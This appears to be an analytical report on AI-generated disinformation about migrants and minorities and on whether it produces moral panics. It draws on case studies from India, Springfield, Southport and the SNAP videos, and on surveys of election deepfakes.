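The way posts enter the data set may also affect the results. AI-made videos typically waited 11.3 hours for their first note, compared with 9.1 hours for genuine videos with false descriptions. If users tend to overlook AI fakes until they become popular, the unpopular ones never get a note, which would raise the virality share. The data set also lacks fakes that fooled everybody and posts deleted by X or the people who posted them. The comparison excludes true posts.

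Even if AI-made posts really are more popular, that popularity may not feed a panic. They got a larger share of their attention as likes, while genuine images and videos with false descriptions got a larger share as reposts and replies. Chrysidis and colleagues think this falsely described material more often starts an argument. It was also far more common, at 60 per cent of the images and 76 per cent of the videos. Someone who wants to anger people about a group can still put a false caption on a real video of a fight, for free and without AI.

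### Makers who are paid by the view

Some of the people who make AI content about British Muslims have never lived in Britain and do not care about its message. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who ran Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers. He told reporters he earned about $1,500 a month from it through a scheme in which Meta, Facebook's owner, pays people for advertisements and popular posts. One video, from the week after war broke out between the United States and Iran, showed Starmer in Islamic dress praising "rape gangs" and had about 400,000 views.

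The man also ran accounts that shared verses from the Quran. He said that AI had made everything on Britain Today, including its name, and that his English was too poor to understand the posts. The reporters doubted that he could have missed all the visual clues. But his explanation was at least possible, whereas before AI he would have needed some English to write for an English audience.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, worked with the Bureau to map a larger network. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) lists 128 Facebook pages and groups that people in Sri Lanka appeared to control, with 1.6 million followers and members in total. More than 90 per cent carried posts about migration, and nearly all of those posts were hostile, but some pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration. One page had represented a Mexican church before it switched to AI-made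 anti-migrant content. Two Reform UK politicians shared the network's posts.

The operator also ran an online academy, where he taught that political subjects go viral fastest. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* identifies him as Geeth Sooriyapura, who claims to have made $300,000 from his pages. He may have exaggerated, since he was selling courses on how to make money from Facebook. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) quotes him as saying that he targets old people "because they are the ones who don't like immigrants".

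Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that in May 2026 the BBC and the Bureau traced another wave of anti-immigration AI videos to makers overseas. Similar content appears outside Britain too. AAP FactCheck's *Foreign Facebook page using AI-generated women to stir immigration outrage* found that a page called Inside Australia operates from Sri Lanka. It shows AI-generated young women protesting against immigration, and many commenters seem to think the women are real.

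In New York, content creators profit from spreading fear of immigrants among other immigrants. In *News Influencers Cash in on The "Criminal Immigrant" Narrative*, Vo and Rabiyah (2026) analysed TikTok posts for Documented, a news organisation that covers the city's immigrant communities. The most popular accounts among Spanish speakers belonged to "news influencers", who present the news themselves, and to content farms, which publish unchecked videos, increasingly made by AI. In 2025, one presenter with a million followers posted 207 videos about alleged crimes, or about four a week. One video, with more than 19 million views, paired a subway surveillance clip with the claim that a "Middle Eastern man" had committed a sexual assault.

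Vo and Rabiyah write that such videos are shaping how New Yorkers see immigrants, especially new arrivals. That is plausible, but post and view counts can't establish it. Their account also makes AI look less important, since a person in a suit presented the video that drew 19 million views. In a Canadian case, Steel's *Stolen Faces* (2026) identified 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used deepfakes of real influencers to push divisive content about the trade war between the United States and Canada. Between early August and November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which averaged about 6,900 views each. Their 22.1 million total views only slightly exceeded the 19 million for the single video with a human presenter.

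Similar businesses made videos about American politics before the midterm elections of November 2026. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) described "ghost creators" who reached millions of viewers with almost identical, sensational videos attacking Democrats. People appeared on camera and AI helped with the writing, so viewers who looked for the flaws of an AI-generated face would have found none. The makers had turned the country's political divisions into a business, which, unlike a party that buys advertisements, can do well whoever wins the election, as long as people keep watching.

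### Makers with a cause

Other makers care about the message. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found accounts that seemed to support Reform UK and posted large amounts of false AI-made content, including imitations of Starmer and London mayor Sadiq Khan. The far-right activist Tommy Robinson reposted an AI-made video of "London in 2050", which gained more than half a million views on X, according to the broadcaster TRT World.

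Germany's far right took up generative AI early. Before the 2024 European elections, Maximilian Krah, a politician in the anti-immigration party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), used AI-made pictures of imaginary German families and staged nationalist demonstrations on TikTok. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025) counted more than 1.3 million views for 28 videos that used such pictures as thumbnails. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) examined 883 posts and found that they commonly targeted refugees, immigrants, LGBTQ+ people, climate activists and opposition parties. Calls for "remigration", meaning the mass deportation of ethnic minorities, drew some of the most engagement.

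Much of this material isn't meant to deceive. A picture of London in 2050 can't be mistaken for a photograph of a real event, and ISD's sample included 102 far-right music videos made with AI. Fact-checkers have little to correct in a song, but it may still strengthen hostility among people who already agree with it, as lurid cartoons and pamphlets did before.

Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a maker wants money or political influence. Steel and the other researchers on the Canadian network concluded that its operator was almost certainly outside North America, but an operator in another country may have either motive. The motive is clearer in the Moldovan case. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) found at least 25 accounts that appeared to work together against the governing party and President Maia Sandu, and that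 urged people to join protests on a particular date.

### Crowds that never gathered

Inventing public opinion may be the most distinctive use of AI in these collections. Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026) describes thousands of AI-made videos of mass protests about Iran, Venezuela and Palestine, which together had 89 million views. The makers wanted to gain followers quickly so they could sell the accounts or earn money from TikTok's rewards scheme. Anyone wanting followers could use the same method for any cause.

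By September 2026, AI-made videos also showed crowds marching for the far right. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) reported many such videos on TikTok, which experts believed were meant to polarise society. Some showed protests in Berlin that never took place, and several of the German ones carried messages friendly to the AfD, according to Faktenfackel's *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok*. Videos of fake British protests were circulating by July. Lead Stories' *London Calling To Stop Falling For Fake UK Protest Videos* (2026) notes that these had arrows pointing to the "like" and "share" buttons and asked viewers to comment with the name of their city. Each comment raises the visible count, so the makers were gathering real signs of popularity for videos of fake protests.

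AI can also invent individual members of the public. Full Fact's *Videos of people giving their views on immigration are AI fakes* (2026) examined clips that looked like street interviews, with a person speaking into a microphone held by someone off-screen. The clips carried an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools.

These videos imitate apparent consensus more directly than any of the other seven conditions for a panic. A fake crowd is much cruder than the AI swarms that worried Schroeder and colleagues, but it gives the same impression that many people have already made up their minds. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that such content distorts "how we think the nation feels about our neighbours".

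Accounts can create this impression without coordinating. The Pakistani operator learned from a video in which somebody asked a chatbot for trending news and turned the answer into a clip. If hundreds of people follow the same advice on the same morning, they will post about the same subject, and a viewer will see dozens of unconnected accounts that agree. The New York editors Fishman studied created a similar impression by all working with the same theme.

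No one knows how many people the fake crowds persuade. Puryear and colleagues tested fake share counts but did not show participants fake crowds. Viewers may also pay more attention to how many real people turn up, which is zero for an invented march.

### New enemies or old ones

If AI content could create folk devils, these collections should include some group that the public had hardly thought about before, presented as a menace, but they include none. The people in the videos are migrants, Muslims, climate activists and well-known politicians, all of whom had enemies before 2022. Starmer, the most frequent target in Full Fact's sample, is a poor example of a folk devil in Cohen's sense because a prime minister has power and a press office.

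The real events also came before the AI-made content. The man in Pakistan had a video about a war the week after it began. *Unrelated and AI-generated images used to suggest far-right protests are spreading* (Jones, 2025) reported that, when a large anti-immigration rally took place in London in September 2025, people shared AI-made and unrelated images to suggest that such protests were spreading across Europe. French farmers protested against a cull of cows that December, and in January *How AI-generated content is imitating farmer protests to drive up clicks* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) described AI-made imitations of farmer protests. The Sri Lankan network's most-viewed post, with 8.3 million views, was about the London rally.

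There is a commercial reason for this. Someone who earns money by the view does best with a subject that people already watch, and Sooriyapura targeted older people because they already disliked immigrants. Teaching an audience to hate somebody new would take longer and might not pay. Partisans may face the same difficulty, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots got extra signatures mainly from people who already supported a cause.

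However, the way researchers collect examples makes them likely to find campaigns against groups that were already being blamed. ISD came across the Sri Lankan network while monitoring hate speech against migrants, and Full Fact looks for claims about matters of public debate. An AI-made campaign against a new target could have run for weeks without either organisation noticing. A better test would record whom a random sample of AI-made posts blames and compare the results with polls from before the posts appeared, but none of these collections allows that comparison.

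Makers might also find a new enemy by accident, through trial and error. They lose almost nothing when a post fails, so they can try many subjects and keep the ones that work. DeSmog found AI-made "rage bait" about energy policy on British Facebook feeds. DW, the German broadcaster, found a video with an invented announcement that the German government had fixed the price of petrol at €3 a litre, and said the video had more than 360,000 views. Invented taxes and prices seem to work because people are already worried about the cost of living. These examples, too, combine a false event with an existing worry and an existing villain.

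AI content can still feed hostility toward an existing folk devil. Full Fact's *More AI videos of small boat crossings circulate on Facebook* describes clips of men landing on English beaches, including one clip with the words "UK BORDERS" and a claim that the media would not show this. Such landings do happen, so the clips are not false in the way the Birmingham mob was, but they may make landings seem more frequent or menacing than they are. Cohen found the same kind of exaggeration in the newspapers of 1964. The clips also provide a steady supply of vivid stories on days when nothing has happened.

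The extra supply may not make much difference. British newspapers had covered the crossings for years before the AI videos appeared, so people who fear the crossings probably already had plenty to read about them. An additional clip may reach someone who avoids the news, or it may replace another post on the same subject in the feed of someone who already sees such posts. The Sri Lankan network's ten most popular posts drew 45 million views in total, but many of those views probably came from people who had seen similar posts that day.

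People who make this content for money may also drop a subject as quickly as they take it up. ISD and PoliticsHome, a British political news site, found that people in Asia appeared to run several Facebook groups supporting Restore Britain, the party led by Rupert Lowe, some with tens of thousands of members. The administrators later changed the names and pictures of some groups and used them to sell firesticks, devices for streaming television. Partisans such as Krah have more reason to keep attacking the same enemy when public interest falls, but they chose their enemies before they had AI.

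## Incidents in which false content met crowds and officials

Most of the AI-made posts that researchers have collected had no observable effect beyond views, likes and comments. In a few episodes since 2017, though, people acted on false content offline by killing strangers, rioting, emptying schools or calling the police. AI played no part in the deadliest of these, a small part in two others and the main part in two more, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much AI adds to ordinary rumour.

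### Child-kidnapping rumours in India, 2017 to 2018

By May 2017, a video was circulating on WhatsApp and Facebook in India that looked like security-camera footage of two men on a motorcycle snatching a child. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that it was an edited version of a longer film about missing children in Karachi, Pakistan. According to The Hindu, an advertising agency had made the film for free to promote child safety, and most of the actors worked for the agency. The edited version left out the part that explained this. People shared it with a photograph of dead children laid out in rows, supposedly in India, that actually showed victims of a 2013 chemical attack in Syria.

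Written warnings travelled with the pictures. In one that News18 (2018) printed, the sender told parents that kidnappers had taken three children from a friend's neighbourhood that morning, and that police said 400 child traffickers had arrived in Hyderabad. Other versions named Bangalore, Chennai or a rural district, and they circulated in at least six languages. The people who rewrote these messages made the threat local by changing a place name and gave it authority by inventing a police statement. They did this by hand, but AI now makes both changes easy.

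Crowds began killing people over such rumours in 2017, but the worst weeks came in the summer of 2018, a year after BOOM exposed the video. In June a mob in the north-eastern state of Assam beat two men to death after they stopped to ask for directions, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts. At the start of July a mob in the western state of Maharashtra killed five men. On 6 July the army rescued three priests from another crowd in Assam, according to DW's *Lynchings fueled by WhatsApp rumors sweep India*. HuffPost India (2018) cites a report that the videos had led to nine deaths in 25 days. Sen (2018), in *The Dark Side of Social Media*, counted 28 people lynched in nine states over the previous year.

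No national figure seems to have vouched for the rumours, and police said they were unfounded. But some local news outlets repeated them, which made them more credible. Parents were also worried about a real problem. AFP (2018) cites government figures of more than 120,000 children abducted or missing in 2016, without a count of how many were later found.

AFP thought the rumours took hold partly because millions of Indians were new to the internet and struggled to tell fact from fiction. Banaji, Bhat and colleagues, in *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, put more weight on prejudice. Many of the victims were outsiders in the places where they died, which is consistent with prejudice, but a frightened parent might suspect a stranger first even without prejudice.

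Officials treated the mobs and the messages as the threat. Police in Malegaon, in Maharashtra, arrested 16 people for trying to kill five suspected "child-lifters", and told The Hindu that most of the 16 already had minor criminal records. The information technology ministry demanded that WhatsApp take responsibility for what its users were spreading. The rumours continued despite these measures. BOOM later put the number of deaths since 2017 at more than thirty and found old clips circulating again. One was a video from Karachi that people now claimed showed a rescue in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh.

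AI could have made the videos harder to expose. BOOM proved that the motorcycle kidnapping was staged by finding the original film, and a synthetic video has no original. AI videos could also have shown streets and clothes that people in each state recognised. But BOOM exposed the video in 2017, and the killings still happened in 2018, so a fake that was harder to expose might not have made much difference.

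### Springfield, Ohio, 2024

Thousands of Haitian immigrants had settled legally in Springfield, a small city in Ohio, and some residents resented how quickly they had arrived. According to Latin Times, the rumour that Haitians were eating local animals seems to have started at a city commission meeting on 27 August 2024, when a resident alleged that they were killing ducks in the park for food. It then spread through local groups online. People also linked Springfield to the story of a woman who had killed a cat. According to WYSU's *I'm really scared for my kids right now* (2024), Mayor Rob Rue said that this case came from Canton, another Ohio city, and that police had found no evidence for any of the claims.

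On 10 September, two weeks after the meeting, Donald Trump repeated the story in a televised presidential debate. His running mate, JD Vance, had also promoted it. Bomb threats began two days after the debate.

- Friday 13 September: schools and government buildings had to evacuate for a second day. ABC News' *Bomb threats close schools and offices after Trump spread false rumors* reported an emailed claim that there were bombs in the homes of the mayor and other officials.
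- Saturday 14 September: somebody emailed Wittenberg University, in Springfield, threatening to shoot Haitians there. It cancelled Sunday's events, received a bomb threat on Sunday and moved Monday's classes online, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Springfield, Ohio* (2024).
- Monday 16 September: two more schools evacuated, and the city cancelled a festival of cultural diversity.
- Tuesday 17 September: state police began to search every school building before the children arrived.

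ABC News' *Ohio town cancels cultural festival after furor over Haitians* reported that Mike DeWine, Ohio's Republican governor, said there had been at least 33 bomb threats in Springfield, all of them hoaxes. Officials said the vast majority came from overseas. DeWine largely blamed a foreign actor but would not name the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Overseas threats hit the Ohio city* (2024). The threats are therefore a poor measure of how much people in Springfield feared or hated Haitians. WCPO's *4 days of threats in Springfield* reported that city officials suspected "swatting", in which a hoaxer reports a false emergency to provoke a large police response. The hoaxes closed schools across the city, and making them did not require AI.

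The rumour drew national attention because Trump and Vance promoted it. When CNN asked Vance why he had done so, he said that the media had ignored Springfield until he and Trump began talking about "cat memes", and that he was willing to "create stories" to get its problems covered, according to AllSides' *Springfield, OH Shaken By National Attention Over Immigration*. He said he meant directing journalists' attention, not inventing facts. Even on that reading, he was describing how a claims-maker can get an issue onto the public agenda with a story he has not confirmed.

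Many of the memes were AI-made pictures of Trump protecting cats and ducks, which his supporters began sharing shortly before the debate. Nobody would have taken them for photographs of real events. They may have helped the rumour by letting people spread the accusation as a joke, without defending it. But the rumour was already about two weeks old, and Trump could have repeated it on television without the memes.

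### The riots after the Southport murders, 2024

On 29 July 2024, a seventeen-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and killed three girls. Within hours, people were claiming online that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker with the invented name "Ali Al-Shakati". Police said the next day that the name was wrong, but a riot broke out in Southport that evening. Over the following week, crowds in many English towns attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers.

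According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the report of an inquiry by MPs, false or unfounded claims about the attacker had 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. The false name appeared in X's list of trending topics and in TikTok's suggested searches. Posts that mentioned Muslims rose by 242 per cent. The committee also cites a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion for the false name. That figure, about 25 times the population of Britain, adds up the followers of the accounts and pages where the name appeared, so it counts many people repeatedly. According to the same source, the name was seen 420,000 times.

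Police could say that the name was false, but the law protected the identity of a suspect under 18 and restricted what they could publish before a trial. Because people were attacking Muslims, police discussed with prosecutors whether to disclose his religion, but they did not disclose it. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) concluded that these limits had left an "information vacuum" that false claims filled, as The Independent reported.

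This criticism is fair, but publishing the suspect's real name did not stop the riots either. On 1 August a judge let journalists identify him as Axel Rudakubana, who was born in Cardiff. Some of the worst violence came that weekend, when anyone could already have learned that the original claim was false. By then many rioters were probably angry about immigration in general and did not need the claim to motivate them.

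The committee heard that AI-generated content had "bolstered" the misinformation, but the examples it gives are modest. Two were probably AI-made Facebook images, one of a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men and the other of Muslim men chasing a blonde toddler. Meta left them up, a decision that its independent Oversight Board later ruled was wrong. These pictures are closer to cartoons than to false evidence. Like the pictures of axe-wielding men in a Birmingham hospital the following year, they were hostile portrayals of people many viewers already feared.

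In the other example, the website Channel3Now published the false name among genuine police statements. One analyst thought this mixture showed that the site was probably using generative AI to gather material from social media and news reports. If so, AI copied a false name that came from somebody else onto a page that looked like news, which made the name slightly more credible. But this is one analyst's inference, and a careless person could also have copied the name.

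Official bodies disagreed somewhat about what caused the riots. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that online activity had "played a key part in driving" the unrest. The police inspectorate for England and Wales found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned or coordinated the disorder, according to *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* (Jacques, 2025). It found that most participants lived locally, and that those who incited them were mainly disaffected individuals, influencers or groups rather than criminal factions or extremists. It considered the causes complex, and found that the speed and volume of online content made the disorder spread further.

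The inspectorate's wording is easier to defend than the MPs', because the MPs had set out to examine social media and took evidence mostly from people who study or regulate it. A witness from the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants did warn them against blaming platforms alone, comparing X to a carrier pigeon and asking whether anyone would blame the pigeon for the message. The comparison leaves out that X, unlike a pigeon, favours the messages that make people angriest. Neither inquiry could establish how large the riots would have been without the invented name, since a real and horrifying murder had happened and other hostile claims were circulating.

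The authorities acted mainly against the rioters. By May 2025 police had made 1,840 arrests and charged 1,103 people. Platforms also removed posts, including 24,000 that Meta reported deleting for breaking its rules on violence and incitement. X's Community Notes did little. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts and found notes on only one.

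### The food-stamp videos, 2025

During the US federal government shutdown that began in October 2025, some 40 million people on SNAP, the food aid programme often called food stamps, were about to lose their payments on 1 November. In the last week of October, a wave of AI-made videos showed supposed recipients shouting at shop staff or threatening to steal. KFF, a health policy organisation that monitors misinformation, found several that reached millions of views within days. It noted that news reports had linked the videos to the "welfare queen", a stereotype of Black women as abusers of public assistance.

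On 31 October the Fox News website published a story about the clips under the headline "SNAP beneficiaries threaten to ransack stores over government shutdown". Mediaite reported that the story quoted the women as if they were real, including one who complained about the seven fathers of her children. Viewers and rival journalists soon pointed out that the women did not exist. Fox changed the headline to "AI videos of SNAP beneficiaries complaining about cuts go viral", as Blavity documented, and rewrote the story to match. According to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*, the new version had an editor's note admitting that some videos appeared to be AI-generated. It no longer mentioned the Fox contributor Brett Cooper, who had called one of the clips "insane" on her YouTube channel.

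This is the clearest example here of a journalist mistaking synthetic posts for public opinion. The error got through because the story fit an old stereotype and was poorly checked. TheWrap identified the writer as a freelance production assistant. Wilkins, in *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People*, accused Fox of running the story to stir up anger against recipients, but nobody has shown that its editors knew the videos were fake. Fox's coverage gave the videos credibility for about two days.

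Another clip appeared to show Walmart shoppers exploiting a fault in SNAP payment cards. Schenk (2025), in *Fake Walmart SNAP EBT Glitch Video Does NOT Show Events In Louisiana*, found that the whole video was AI-made. Grok, X's chatbot, had wrongly described it as 2013 footage from Mansfield and Springhill, Louisiana. Shoppers in those towns did empty Walmart shelves during a card failure that October, which probably explains Grok's answer. Anyone who checked the story would have found genuine news reports that seemed to confirm it. Apparently nobody planned this link between the fake video and the real event.

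The videos cannot have caused the cut in payments, because the shutdown had already caused it. Their makers could at most hope to reduce public sympathy for the people who lost money. Payments resumed after the shutdown ended in mid-November, and the videos were no longer topical. No poll compared public opinion of recipients before and after the videos, so it is unclear whether they changed anyone's mind. KFF's evidence consists of view counts, and many viewers may have watched for entertainment or in disbelief.

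### The "homeless man" prank, 2025

In the autumn of 2025, teenagers began using AI to add a dishevelled stranger to photographs of their homes. They sent the pictures to their parents, claimed the man had come in, and posted the frightened replies on TikTok. According to Police1, a news site for American police officers, making such a picture took only one written instruction to an image tool, such as a request for a homeless man on the sofa.

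The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of AI incidents compiled from news reports, and its first record of the AI-generated home intruder prank is from Ireland. *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* (OECD, 2025) cites press reports from 3 and 4 October that describe Irish police going out to hoaxes. Early that month, police in Round Rock, Texas, received two emergency calls after teenagers staged fake home invasions by text message. In England, Dorset Police sent officers after a call from a parent they described as "extremely concerned", according to NBC News in *'AI homeless man prank' on social media prompts concern from local authorities*. *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank* (Najib, 2025) reported that police in Michigan, New York and Wisconsin had issued warnings by 16 October.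 Later that month the prank reached China, where police warned that it might be illegal.

AI was essential to the prank. A teenager could always have texted a parent that a stranger was in the house, but the picture made the claim believable, and few teenagers had the skill to fake one before AI. The prank also shows that a fabrication can reach very few people and still get an official response. Each picture was meant for one person, who trusted the sender, recognised the room and called the police. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, pointed out that their officers had to treat such a call as a burglary in progress.

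The same features kept the alarm from growing. Parents who learned that there was no intruder had no reason to warn the neighbours, and the police were angry with the teenagers. No town was reported to have turned against homeless people because of the prank, although Salem police were right that it dehumanised them. Somebody with worse intentions might send neighbours pictures of the same "intruder" at different doors on one street, but officers would start comparing the reports once several came in.

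Such incidents are hard to count. OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025) classes the prank as an incident because it wasted police time. In OECD's *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China* (2025), the classification varies between news articles, and one article is classed only as "complementary information" because nobody suffered harm. A rising count of AI incidents may therefore partly reflect how reporters describe them.

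### Were any of these moral panics?

The table compares the five episodes with the five marks of a moral panic.

| Episode | Concern | Hostility | Consensus | Disproportion | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | High | Lethal | Local | Yes: police found no kidnappers among the victims | Came in waves |
| Springfield | High | Yes, but foreign hoaxes exaggerate it | No | Yes: no evidence of pet-eating | A few weeks |
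| Southport | High | Violent | No | Yes: the suspect was not an asylum seeker | About ten days |
| Food-stamp videos | Not measured | Visible online | No | Probably | Days |
| Homeless-man prank | Brief, in single households | Little sign of it | No | Yes: there was no intruder | About a month |

The Indian rumours come closest to a moral panic. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, who counted the rumours about Jewish shopkeepers in Orléans as a panic, would presumably include them. Garland might not, because people seem to have feared kidnappers as a direct danger to their children, with little talk of national moral decline. The folk devil was also unusually vague. "Child-lifters" could mean any stranger, and crowds that killed strangers did not go on to demand action against a recognisable class of people.

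The American and British cases lacked consensus. In Springfield, the mayor and a governor from Trump's own party contradicted the rumour. Commentators mocked Fox within two days. In Britain, the government treated the rioters as the threat and imprisoned many of them. These episodes were closer to what Garland called culture wars. Such episodes can still do great harm, as they did to mosque-goers in Southport and Haitian children in Springfield.

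Springfield and Southport also show that false content can do this harm even when few officials believe it. In the dog cases, ministers adopted the public's alarm and turned it into law. In Springfield and Southport, officials promptly denied the false claims, but violence or threats followed anyway. The denials seem to have done more to prevent consensus than to stop a few hundred determined people from acting.

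### Did synthetic content start any of them?

The rumours in India involved no AI, and those in Springfield and Southport began with claims made by people, with AI-generated images following later. Only the food-stamp videos and the prank began with synthetic content, and neither became a moral panic. The videos came closer, since they had a folk devil, a very large audience and, for two days, support from a major news organisation. But the folk devil was decades old, and the anxiety about payments came from the shutdown.

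An earlier image caused wider alarm. On the morning of 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-made photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and the American stock market briefly fell. In *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, judged the lasting effects minimal. The incident had no folk devil, so it was closer to a hoax than to a moral panic.

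CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, published in late 2024, also offers an explanation for AI's small role in that year's episodes. Criminals had quickly adopted AI for fraud, where it gave them a large advantage. People spreading false narratives gained less from it, because they could still mislead with genuine footage, edited or taken out of context. The Karachi film is an example. This difference may be smaller now, since AI video has improved and the food-stamp clips would have been expensive to stage with actors.

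Evidence from 2026 is harder to judge because it mostly describes content rather than what people did about it. The Moldovan accounts urged people to protest on a particular date, which shows what their makers intended, but a crowd might have turned out for other reasons. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, whose British sample runs to March 2026, sorted the possible consequences of the false items by whom they might affect. Ten involved members of a particular group, such as Jews, Muslims, trans people or the police, and 39 involved a large part of society. Most of the risks they identified were therefore broad, such as lower trust or changed political attitudes, and could build up without any panic.

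Some panics may also have begun with a fake that nobody detected. In a CSIS experiment, nearly 1,300 North Americans correctly distinguished AI-made media from genuine media 51.2 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Police would probably discover that a reported murder was invented, but they seldom investigate a reported insult on a bus, so an undetected fake is more likely to be one of a panic's minor stories than its first event.

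## Surveys, and whether alarm about AI fakes is itself a panic

The CSIS experiment suggests that people can hardly tell AI-made media from genuine media, which gives them some reason to worry about fakes. But several scholars think the worry goes beyond the evidence, and that the officials, journalists and experts who warn about AI disinformation have become claims-makers in a panic of their own. People easily overestimate how many others a falsehood has fooled, and the best-known example is the 1938 radio play The War of the Worlds.

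### The Martian broadcast of 1938

On 30 October 1938 CBS broadcast *The War of the Worlds*, a radio play that Orson Welles and his company performed partly as news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The *New York Times* headline was "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact", and the *Chicago Herald and Examiner* ran "Radio Fake Scares Nation", according to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*. The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril studied the episode in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). His team estimated that 6 million people heard the play, 1.7 million took it for news and 1.2 million were frightened, according to Time's *Radio*.

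Other counts from the time look very different.

| Who counted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C. E. Hooper, a ratings company, by telephone to 5,000 households | That evening | About 2% were listening |
| *Long Island Daily Press*, by telephone to 50 people | That evening | Four were listening, none upset |
| American Institute of Public Opinion, in a national poll | Six weeks later | 12% said they had heard it |

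The household survey comes from *Page from the Past* (2016), and the newspaper's calls from the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*. The 12 per cent would mean almost 12 million listeners, which is far too high according to a critique of Cantril on the website Serendip Studio. Newspapers had written about the broadcast for weeks by the time people were asked, and some may have remembered listening to a programme they had only read about. On the same scale, 2 per cent would be about 2 million people, a third of Cantril's estimate.

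By Cantril's figures, one listener in five was frightened, which would be 400,000 people in an audience of 2 million. Even that is probably too many. *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth*, in the Daily Beast, cites Schwartz, who wrote a book on the broadcast. He thinks Cantril deliberately interviewed too many frightened people and ignored survey data from listeners who knew the play was fiction. The BBC also points out that people can be frightened without panicking.

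Some people were certainly alarmed, since they telephoned newspapers that night. The dispute is over why newspapers described a terrified nation when so few people were alarmed. Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic* reports that the historians Pooley and Socolow think newspapers fanned the story because they feared radio as a rival. Schwartz doubts this, because newspaper circulation rose along with radio's popularity. Frank Stanton later recalled that listeners had taken the play as a prank, but as a CBS executive he had every reason to remember it that way.

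### The case that AI fakes have caused a panic of their own

Scholars applied the concept of moral panic to disinformation before generative AI became popular. In 2020 the journalism scholar Matt Carlson described the alarm over fake news in the 2016 American election as an "informational moral panic" in which social media was the deviant. Aguerri, Gatti and Jiménez, in *Moral panics in social media times*, use fear of disinformation as an example of how panics now work. In their account, news media compete every day to provoke outrage, which may prevent any one panic from becoming as solid and lasting as those Cohen studied. But the brief panics form around the same long-standing anxieties and strengthen them, so the next one starts more easily.

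Simon and Altay make the fullest version of the argument about AI in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). They borrow psychologist Amy Orben's idea of a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public and institutions overreact to each new technology and learn little from the last time. They think several groups have reasons to overstate what AI can do to elections. Technology companies benefit if customers and investors think their products are powerful. Bold predictions get more attention than cautious ones. Politicians like to be seen acting and may prefer talking about AI to harder subjects, such as inequality. Simon and Altay add that some people raise the alarm from experience, having watched governments use digital tools for surveillance or incitement.

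The elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote, were a test of the predictions. One commentator had warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Simon and Altay collected what researchers and fact-checkers found afterwards:

| Where | What they counted | Share that AI had made |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by fact-checkers | 1.9% |
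| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking group | 1,695 fact checks | 1.35% |
| United States | Misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral AI fakes in Britain's 2024 general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. They found no evidence that the fakes had meaningfully affected the results.

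The most frightening example came from Slovakia, where a fake recording in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 election. The pro-Russian candidate won, and some people called it the first election swung by a deepfake. According to a study cited by Simon and Altay, that explanation is too simple, because many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia.

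A small share of AI content doesn't prove a small effect, since one convincing fake could matter more than a hundred crude ones. To address this, Simon and Altay make a second argument, that political persuasion of any kind seldom works. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. They also think people mostly seek out falsehoods that suit them, so a larger supply wouldn't increase demand.

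This is good evidence about elections but weaker evidence about moral panics. Party loyalty can last a lifetime, but Loo found that concern about crime can rise sharply within months. A fake that changes fewer than one vote in a thousand might therefore still add to people's fears.

### Claims-makers without a folk devil

The alarm about AI fakes shows concern, a good deal of consensus and, at least for the 2024 elections, disproportion. It fits the other two marks of a moral panic, hostility and volatility, less well. The number of news stories that mentioned AI, elections and threats together rose after 2022 and had declined by May 2025, which looks like volatility, but the wider alarm about false news has lasted since 2016.

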